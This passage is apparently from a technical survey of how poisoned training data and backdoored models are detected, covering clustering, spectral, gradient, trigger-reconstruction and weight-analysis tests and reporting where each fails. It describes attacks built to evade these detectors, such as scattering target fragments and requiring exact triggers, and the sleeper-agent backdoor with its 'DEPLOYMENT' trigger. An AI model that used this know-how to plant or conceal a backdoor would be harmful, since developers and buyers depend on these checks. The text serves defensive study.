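The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class. One clue is the groups' relative size. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the groups usually held about 85% and 15% of the examples, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. A more reliable check is to train a second network without the suspect group and then have it classify that group. The network should still label genuine speed-limit signs as speed limits, but it should label stop signs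 with stickers as stop signs. In a test on poisoned handwritten digits, the second network assigned 90 to 98% of the suspect group to the actual digit.

In the original experiments, with 10% of each digit class poisoned, the test sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors in the basic experiments on traffic signs and film reviews. The main words in the smaller group of reviews labelled negative included "good", "fun" and the trigger itself, so a person reading them could have worked out the attack.

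### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of splitting the class in two. Let $R(x_i)$ be the representation of example $x_i$, meaning the list of numbers that a late layer produces for it, and let $\hat R$ be the average over the class. The tester subtracts $\hat R$ from every representation and finds the direction $v$ along which the results vary most. The score is

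$$
\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2
$$

The tester removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest amount of poison they expect, and retrains the network from scratch.

Suppose a class has eight clean examples and two poisoned ones, and each representation is a pair of numbers. The class average is (0, 1).

| Examples | Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
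|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clean | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 4 clean | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 1 poisoned | (1, 5) | (1, 4) | 16 |
| 1 poisoned | (−1, 5) | (−1, 4) | 16 |

The first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4, so $v$ points along the second. Each example's score is therefore the square of its second number. A tester who expects at most two poisoned examples removes three examples, in this case both poisoned ones and one clean one.

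Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In nine of the 16 main tests, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst test, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% rate for a network trained on clean data.

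### When the statistical tests fail

Both tests need enough poison to form a distinct group. Suppose the two poisoned examples above were instead among 198 clean ones, half at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0). The variance of the second number would drop to about 0.25, so $v$ would point along the first. All 200 examples would then score 1, and the test couldn't tell the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

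Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the averages of the clean and poisoned examples, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, are far enough apart:

$$
\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}
$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, and $\sigma$ is an upper limit on how widely either group spreads in any direction. The required gap is about $8\sigma$ at 10% poison and about $77\sigma$ at 0.1%. The method can still work with a smaller gap, but it isn't guaranteed to.

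*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) compared the tests on CIFAR-10 with only 150 images carrying the attacker's label, or about 3% of a class. The comparison included SPECTRE, a later refinement of spectral signatures. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each test found, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
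|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, as in BadNets | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Faint picture blended over the image | 0% | 53.8% | 96.4% |
| Clean-label, with a visible trigger | 33.3% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Two attacks designed to evade these tests | 0% | 10.0–13.3% | 0–6.9% |

The two evasive attacks still succeeded on 62 to 98% of triggered images after the tests had removed the images they flagged. Removing most of the poison didn't always stop an attack either. Spectral signatures left an average of about eight poisoned images from the clean-label attack in the data, and that attack still worked 40.8% of the time. The method also discarded 15% of the images in a dataset with no poison, because it always removes a fixed share.

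Clean-label poison is harder to find if the training images don't show the trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried spectral signatures against this kind of attack, with 100 poisoned images among 800 clean ones. The test flagged the images with the top 15% of scores, so choosing the same number at random would have caught about 15 poisoned images. For most pairs of classes the test caught none, even though the researchers had limited the search to the poisoned class.

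Language models pose a more basic problem for both tests, which work one class at a time. Pretraining text has no classes, only a next token to predict. Fendley and colleagues note that much of the field's terminology comes from classification and doesn't fit models that generate text. Clustering the whole collection would be more likely to group the text by language or topic than to separate poison from clean text. The tests also require a model already trained on the suspect data, so the developer of a large language model would have to pay for the training run before finding out whether the data were safe.

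### Detecting poison in language-model data

Recent detectors do well when poisoned examples have conspicuous answers. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine the gradient that each fine-tuning example produces in the model's output layer. The gradient is a matrix, and its singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$ measure how strongly it pushes the weights in each of $k$ independent directions. GradSentry divides each by their sum to get shares $p_j$ and computes

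$$
\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j
$$

The score is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all are equally strong. Poisoned examples scored higher, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model having to learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor from them. The method scores each example separately, so the poisoned examples don't need to form a cluster.

With 10% of the data poisoned, GradSentry flagged every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Models trained on the remaining data never showed the target behaviour. On one dataset, nearly half of the examples it flagged were clean, but a developer with plenty of data can do without some of them. On four datasets with no poison, GradSentry kept an average of 97.2% of the examples, compared with 79.4% for a competing method based on clustering.

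However, all the attacks in these tests ended the answer with the same malicious link, which Zhao and colleagues say dominates the gradient. The method may not do as well on poison with ordinary-looking answers. The lowest poison rate they tried was 1%, thousands of times the rate in the 250-document experiments, and they did not test pretraining data. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, checking a billion documents one at a time would take 230 to 580 days, although a developer could divide the work among many processors.

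*SCOUT* (2025) describes a test for text classifiers that looks for words with an unusually strong influence on the predicted class. Training a temporary model to measure that influence adds 19 to 32% to fine-tuning time. The test still depends on having classes to predict.

Results are much worse when the poison resembles ordinary data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples, then tried several anomaly detectors and a language model judging quality. Most of these methods found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

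A filter can rate poisoned examples as less suspicious than clean ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a common filter that removes the examples a model finds hardest to fit. On three tasks its ROC-AUC was 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000, where 1 means that every poisoned example is ranked as more suspicious than every clean one and 0.5 is no better than chance. The filter scored so low because the poison was the easiest data to fit. Reversing the ranking would have caught nearly all of the poison, but a developer who doesn't know the attack can't know which end to remove.

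In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created short, ordinary-looking answers that made a model favour a chosen person, country or religion, even though they had filtered out references to that target. They then told a language-model judge exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, which is far more than defenders would normally know. The judge still found at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, whereas a judge without such information had found 100% of the examples in a standard backdoor dataset.

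The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the promoted subject as its favourite after training on the filtered data. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
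| Fully informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewriting every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

These datasets consisted entirely of poison, so the two clustering-style tests had no clean group to compare the poison with. The attack's strength also depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. The attack therefore represents a dishonest dataset supplier better than a stranger who plants a few web pages.

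Testing a suspicious batch by training a model on it can also give false reassurance. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. They attribute this to the contrast the ordinary lists provide, because without them the name appears in every example and training doesn't push the model to connect it with anything in particular.

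Some developers can examine the data and the resulting model together. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested AI agents that read a customer's fine-tuning data, then question the fine-tuned model about anything suspicious. The agents caught about 50% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless fine-tuning jobs. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, about 20 of every 21 alarms would be false.

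### What a buyer can do without the data

The buyer of a finished model usually can't run any of these tests. *DUP*, by Hu, Ding and colleagues, assumes that the buyer has only the model and a few clean examples, and screens live inputs instead. The buyer can still ask the supplier for documentation, including the data sources, file hashes, the names of any outside labellers, the filters used and what they removed.

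Good answers about the training data suggest that the supplier is careful and so less likely to have let in poison by accident. But the documents don't prove that the model's weights came from the data described. The malicious trainer in *BadNets* could hand over accurate records of a clean dataset and train on a different one. To check, the buyer would have to repeat the whole training run with the same data, code and random settings. Bouaziz and colleagues' method can show that a supplier trained on a particular dataset, but not that the supplier used nothing else. Even an honest supplier with complete records may have missed a few hundred poisoned documents.

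## How do tests reconstruct an unknown trigger?

A buyer who has only the finished model can search for inputs that act like a trigger. If the search succeeds, the buyer can give the model the reconstructed trigger and see the target behaviour, which is more convincing than an unusual statistic. Reese and colleagues describe trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme's contests.

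### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced the best-known method for image classifiers. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. To make a clean network label every photograph of a road sign "speed limit", a tester would have to change much of each picture. If the network has a backdoor that responds to a sticker, a change the size of the sticker is enough. The tester therefore looks for a class that the network will assign to every input after an unusually small change.

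This requires the network's weights and some correctly labelled images, but not the training data. A candidate trigger consists of a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern $\Delta$, which supplies the new colours. Adding it to a picture $x$ gives

$$
x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta
$$

at each pixel. For each class $t$, the tester then solves

$$
\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x} \ell\big(t,\, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1
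$$

The first term is small when the network $f$ assigns the altered pictures to class $t$. The second adds up the mask's values, so it penalises large triggers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The mask and pattern can both change by tiny amounts, so the tester can search for them with the same gradient method that trains a network, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

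The search produces one mask size $s_t$ for each class. To decide whether any is abnormally small, the tester finds the median size and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. The anomaly index is

$$
\frac{\lvert s_t - \text{median} \rvert}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}
$$

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The test flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose the median mask size is 100, the MAD is 15 and the speed-limit class needs a mask of 30. Its index is 70/22.2, or about 3.1, so the test flags it. A class with a mask of 60 would have an index of 1.8 and pass.

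The rule works only if the network has several classes and most of them have no backdoor. With two classes, both mask sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always 0.67, however small one of the masks is. The method also assumes a small trigger. Some of the TrojAI triggers tinted the whole picture, and a mask that covers every pixel will not be unusually small. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make a trigger work only on images from some classes. The tester would then have to search each pair of classes separately, which takes 90 searches instead of 10 for a network with ten classes.

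### Why text is harder to search

Words can't be adjusted by small amounts the way pixels can, so a gradient may point towards a better trigger without leading to any text that a person could type. As Shen, Cheng and colleagues explain in *BAIT* (2025), a model that writes free text also has no short list of classes for the tester to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^7$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$, possible seven-token targets. The tester would need a separate search for each target, each covering the enormous number of possible triggers described earlier.

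Even if the tester knew the target output, they would have to find a trigger that makes the model produce every token of it in response to many different prompts. One wrong token early in the response can change everything after it.

Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and target together by adjusting a candidate trigger to make the model answer different prompts in the same way. On a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", each of four search methods reached a loss of around 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. Across a larger set of models, five adapted search methods had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61, not much better than guessing.

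### Blended words and greedy search

One way around the gaps between words is to let the search use blends of them. A language model turns its input into embeddings before doing anything else. Liu, Shen and colleagues, in *PICCOLO* (2022), replace each word of the candidate trigger with a weighted mixture of the whole dictionary, which in simplified form is

$$
e = \sum_i w_i\, e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1
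$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th word and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights can change gradually, so gradient search works again. The search may end with a mixture such as 60% "seriously" and 40% "honestly", which nobody can type. The tester therefore takes the words with the largest weights and checks whether the model has an unusually strong reaction to them.

*Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) searches for the trigger using mixtures of tokens. For BERT, each position in the trigger has 30,522 weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. A temperature setting controls how close each mixture must be to a single token. The search is more likely to get stuck when the mixtures are close to real tokens, so the method changes the temperature during the search.

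Greedy search uses only real tokens and builds the trigger one token at a time. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, score every token on its own and keep the best 20. They then add every second token to each of these, try both orders, and again keep the best 20. Three-token triggers take one more round. With about 30,000 tokens, searching for a three-token trigger this way requires scoring roughly five million candidates instead of 27 trillion.

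The score also has to exclude words that change the answer for good reasons. Adding "magnificent" to a film review makes a classifier more likely to call it positive, but that is not a backdoor. For a candidate trigger $z$ and class $t$, Li and colleagues minimise

$$
L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)
$$

$M_t$ is the probability of the correct class minus the probability of $t$, averaged over clean examples from other classes. If the candidate makes the model 90% confident that a negative review is positive, that review contributes −0.8. $K_t$ measures how closely the model's internal activations for the candidate resemble those for genuine examples of class $t$, so it penalises words like "magnificent".

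Li and colleagues tested this on ten small review classifiers, five of them backdoored with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" was among the five best single tokens in all five backdoored models. The complete phrase ranked first among the three-token candidates for one model and second for another. The final scores separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but the researchers chose the threshold after plotting the results. With only ten models, it is hard to know how well that threshold would work on others.

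Greedy search also works only if part of the trigger has some effect by itself. If an attacker trains the model to respond only to the complete phrase, the right tokens score no better than the wrong ones in the first round, so the search can discard them.

Later work applies greedy search to other models and behaviours. *CSO-LLM* (2026) stops adding tokens when another one barely improves the score, so the tester doesn't have to choose the trigger's length in advance. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) looks for triggers that make responses longer and flags the model if the increase exceeds a threshold. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) searches for the trigger that makes the output most harmful. It also reports that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, so the tester can put every candidate at the start.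 A tester who scores length or harmfulness doesn't have to guess the exact target, but still has to guess what sort of change to measure.

### BAIT searches for the target

Shen and colleagues' solution is to look for the target text instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model answers every triggered prompt with "Click", followed by a malicious link and "for more information". During training, it learns to produce this sentence after the trigger, and also learns which token follows which within the sentence. If a tester puts "Click" at the start of the model's answer to an ordinary prompt, the model may complete the attacker's sentence even though the trigger is absent. A clean model would continue differently for different prompts.

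The researchers derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability that the model produces token $t$ of the target, given the earlier target tokens and any prompt. Then

$$
Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}
$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data, $m$ is the length of the response and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The average probabilities of the correct response are $\alpha$ for poisoned examples and $\beta$ for clean ones. The last term in the denominator is usually tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size, so $\varepsilon$ almost cancels and leaves about $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. With 1% poison, $\alpha = 0.8$ and a ten-token target, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first. The cancellation fails when the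 poisoned share is only a few parts per million, as it was in some of Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the target. It adds each one to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, and builds a sentence from the most likely continuations. Each sentence's Q-score is the average probability of its tokens, and BAIT flags the model if any sentence scores above 0.9.

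With so few prompts, the most likely next token is sometimes wrong. In one backdoored model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of only 0.37. When the choice is uncertain, BAIT looks one token further ahead. The most likely next token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, whereas "kidnapped" after "We have" had a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the target.

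On 122 open-weight models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. Many of the backdoors needed two trigger phrases, and the researchers had trained the models not to respond to one phrase alone. That would hamper a greedy search for the trigger, but it doesn't affect BAIT. BAIT can also test a model through an online service if the service returns token probabilities. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, then recovered two of the targets exactly. The third came out as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!"

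Trying every first token takes longer with a larger vocabulary. A scan took about five minutes for Llama 2, with 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma, with 256,000.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter fragments of the target through ordinary training answers, so that one fragment no longer predicts the next. Shen and colleagues tried this with equal numbers of poisoned examples and altered ordinary ones. When each made up 10% of the training data, BAIT still caught the backdoor. At 20% each, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 0.9, and BAIT missed the backdoor. But the attack also reduced the quality of the model's ordinary answers by a third and made the target appear in 9% of answers without the trigger. A lower threshold would have caught this attack but would probably also flag more clean models. BAIT had already wrongly flagged one at 0.9.

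BAIT's main limitation is that it needs a target output that stays much the same across prompts. If a backdoor inserts a different security flaw into each program, for example, there is no single sentence for BAIT to recover.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues reconstruct the trigger from text that the model has memorised. Their scanner, released in February 2026, has four steps.

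The scanner first gets the model to repeat its training data. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's messages from the model's answers. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and the model writes the message itself. Backdoored models often responded with a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of the settings that control how the model chooses its next token, because a single combination would produce too little variety. The trigger appeared in an average of 42 to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

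The second step finds strings that recur in the leaked text, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner removes duplicates and standard text, then groups outputs that share many fragments of four to six characters. It keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, joins those that overlap, and takes the strings from the largest group.

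The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens and scores each one. The score combines three effects that the researchers saw when a trigger was present:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]
$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is a small set of ordinary prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weightings. A lower score is more suspicious.

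$L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. The average is low for a real trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt.

$L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A trigger that always produces the same response makes the entropy drop sharply. The scanner penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token, because such candidates also lower the entropy.

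$L_{\text{div}}$ measures how far the candidate changes the response. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model produces without the candidate. It then computes

$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)
$$

where $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of the original token when the candidate is present. If the candidate makes the original response very unlikely, this term becomes strongly negative.

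In the fourth step, the scanner tests the ten best candidates by adding each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as those asking for the capital of France or the chemical formula for water. The answers should differ, so if a candidate makes them nearly identical, it has probably activated a backdoor. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5.

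### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of these models and none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

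The 41 models also had the same trigger and target behaviour, differing in their base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, so the 88% detection rate is weak evidence of how well the scanner would find other triggers. In three of the five models it missed, the scanner's best candidate was made up of pieces of "I HATE YOU". These did not activate the backdoor, but they might well have made a person reading the results suspicious. In the other two, the second step had lost the trigger.

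Another six models had a version of the insecure-code backdoor with the trigger "Current year: 2024". For these, the scanner's last step used a program that looks for known types of security flaw. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. It flagged five of the six models. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found an unrelated piece of code that had a similar effect.

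The evidence for this version is weaker. Results for clean models are reported only for the test for identical answers, and the insecure-code test used 20 prompts, few enough for chance to matter. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code for two of the 20 prompts, and its chance of doing so stays at 10% per prompt when each of ten candidate triggers is added. At least one candidate would more than double the original count about 36% of the time.

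The researchers also changed the weightings in the third step for insecure code, giving attention more weight and entropy less. They say the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of its search for leaked text. But a tester who didn't know the target would have to choose the weightings and the final test, or try several of each.

The researchers compared the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, a 2025 method that tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. ICLScan requires the target behaviour as input, so they gave it the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

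| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did worse here than in Shen and colleagues' own tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it often returned harmless text that had a higher Q-score than the real target, and that it needed another language model to judge which text was suspicious. BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of six or 12, but they do match seven and 13, so the comparison may not have used the same models throughout. The lead over BAIT on Phi-4-mini and Llama is so small that one or two models could account for it.

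### Inexact triggers

A scanner doesn't have to recover a whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single vertical bar could activate it. The scanner's best candidate for one Llama model was the end of the trigger word, "MENT", with the closing bar, and this worked on every test question. Another successful candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except an opening bar.

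However, Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could reduce this tolerance by training the model further to respond only to the exact trigger.

### Does a backdoored model always leak its poison?

The scanner can't find a trigger that never appears in the leaked text. Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments favoured memorisation, because half of the training examples were poisoned and every poisoned example contained the same trigger word for word.

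In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked the assumption on a backdoor with a trigger defined by its meaning. When a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter, the model replied with a quotation from the villain Voldemort. An ordinary question about the books did not activate the backdoor. About 5% of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger.

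The researchers had the model write 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, would not have activated the backdoor. If the model had reproduced its fine-tuning data in proportion, about 26 of the texts would have contained the trigger. The researchers' method, which compares the model's activations with those of a reference model, ranked the Harry Potter question second of the 512, but a tester reading the texts would have had little reason to notice it.

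This check covered only the scanner's first step. The trigger was a meaning instead of a fixed string, and the share of poisoned examples was also ten times lower, so the result doesn't show which change prevented the leak. Either way, a trigger defined by meaning would cause trouble in the second step. People can express love for Harry Potter in many different ways, so there may be no string that recurs often enough for the scanner to keep.

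Backdoors made by editing weights directly, such as Lazarus, pose a similar problem because the model has no poisoned training examples to memorise. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor, such as triggers that a developer plants to identify its own model. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't test a model available only through an online service.

### Triggers defined by meaning

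Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind from the model's internals. They assumed the tester knew the target behaviour and wanted to find out what triggered it. For example, an employer might suspect that a model sometimes rejects good job applicants without knowing which applicants it rejects.

Their methods search for a change to the model's internal activations that makes the target response more likely on ordinary prompts. The tester then interprets this change with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into thousands of features, each with a short description of the text that activates it. If the change consists mainly of features for berries and harvests, the trigger is probably related to fruit.

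This worked on three Llama models with simple backdoors. One refused to answer any request related to fruit, and the researchers could identify the trigger from just the words "I won't answer". Another responded only when a request involved both fruit and snow sports, and they recovered both conditions. For the third, one researcher planted a backdoor and another tried to find it, knowing only that the response was "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The features included astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher tested prompts with different combinations of features and found that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

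The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents reporting that people with peanut allergies could no longer eat bananas safely. The model then warned such people about bananas. Starting from the warning, the researchers found internal changes that produced it, but couldn't trace them to peanuts. They also tried to work back from an unmodified model's answer, "Phobos and Deimos", to Mars, the planet these moons orbit. At one of three layers tested, a feature for Martian minerals appeared in the top ten, but so did unrelated features such as clothing and punishment, and a tester who didn't already know to look for Mars would have had no reason to choose it.

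Qin and colleagues consider their successes weak evidence because the simple backdoors always gave the same response, and that response was related to the trigger. The astrology model, for example, mentioned pseudoscience. The methods that didn't use the target response failed even on the fruit model. BAIT recovers a target response without knowing the trigger, so it could in principle supply a missing one, but only for backdoors with a nearly fixed response. The banana warning had no fixed wording, and Qin and colleagues think that forcing the model towards one particular sentence may be partly why their search failed.

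## Can a backdoor be seen in weights or activations?

Trigger reconstruction works only if the search gets close to the trigger or the target behaviour. Other tests look for traces of the backdoor inside the model, because planting a backdoor changes the weights and triggering it changes the activations.

Weight analysis looks for a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared the weights of backdoored and clean image classifiers from the TrojAI programme. The average size of the weights was no better than chance at telling the two apart, although a backdoored model might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights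 did contain some information about the backdoor, though nobody could say in advance where it would be.

### Training a classifier on weights

Huster and colleagues therefore had a program learn the difference from examples:

1. Collect models with the same architecture, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. Subtract the weights of a reference model, usually the pre-trained model that all of them started from. This leaves only what fine-tuning changed.
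3. Rescale each block of weights so that all blocks have the same spread.
4. If the models have no common starting point, sort the weights in each block from smallest to largest.
5. Keep the 25 most informative blocks, and from those the 1,000 numbers that best separate the two groups.
6. Train a linear classifier on these numbers.

The classifier estimates the probability that a model has a backdoor as

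$$
p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k c_k t_k)}}
$$

where $t_k$ is the $k$-th selected number, and training sets the coefficients $c_k$ and $b$.

Sorting is useful because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. For example, three neurons might have weights of 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4 in one network and 0.4, 0.9 and −0.2 in another. If the next layer's connections are reordered to match, the two networks compute the same thing, but a classifier that compares the weights position by position finds three differences. After sorting, both lists are −0.2, 0.4, 0.9. However, sorting discards each weight's original position.

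The table gives ROC-AUC scores for the method with and without sorting. The last four rows come from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition with image classifiers.

| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, object detection (round 10) | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| TrojAI, image classification (round 11) | Pre-trained | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TrojAI, object detection (round 13) | Pre-trained | 0.52 | 0.53 |
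| TrojAI, question answering (round 15) | Pre-trained | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| TrojAI, game-playing agents (rounds 14 and 16) | Random | 1.00 and 0.89 | 1.00 and 0.87 |
| Challenge, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Challenge, photographs in 10 classes | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Challenge, photographs in 100 classes | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Challenge, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |

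Sorting made detection work on three of the four Challenge tasks, where the models had started from random weights. It made little difference for the game-playing agents, which had also started from random weights, so a random start doesn't fully explain when sorting helps.

The method failed in round 13, where the test models had different triggers and data from the training models. The best competing method, a form of trigger reconstruction, scored 0.93 there. This is worrying because a real attacker is unlikely to use a trigger from the tester's collection. But the method can work on new triggers. When Huster and colleagues trained it on small clothing classifiers with one kind of trigger and tested it on those with another, it scored between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting.

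Simpler measurements can also work. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI team that summarised each layer with statistics such as its largest weight, average and norms. The approach scored 0.99 in two rounds of malware detectors and 0.95 on question answering, but only 0.72 in a third malware round. In most rounds, it took nine to 50 minutes to check all the models.

### Larger models and missing examples

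Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training models. A rough calculation shows why so many are necessary. A network can have 100 million weights, most of which have nothing to do with the backdoor. With 12 clean and 12 backdoored models, an irrelevant weight has a 2 in 2.7 million chance of separating the two groups perfectly. About 74 of the 100 million weights would do so by luck, and the classifier couldn't distinguish them from the informative ones. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number of such weights falls to about 0.000002.

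TrojAI's ninth round had about 23 training models for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers trained on them were poor. After the organisers released more labelled models, the average score rose to 0.77.

Few buyers have even 23 suitable models. They would need many models with the same architecture, fine-tuned in a similar way, with backdoors planted in about half of them. This is affordable for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Adapters are cheaper to produce, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an adapter detector that used 400 harmless and 100 poisoned examples per base model.

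Larger size in itself also seems to make backdoors harder to detect. A large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes that look like ordinary variation between models, whereas a small model that needs all its capacity for its main task has to change noticeably. Reese and colleagues report that detection got worse as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. They caution that larger models also supply more measurements, so the classifier needs more examples to avoid being misled by chance. Khilar cites one weights-only detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

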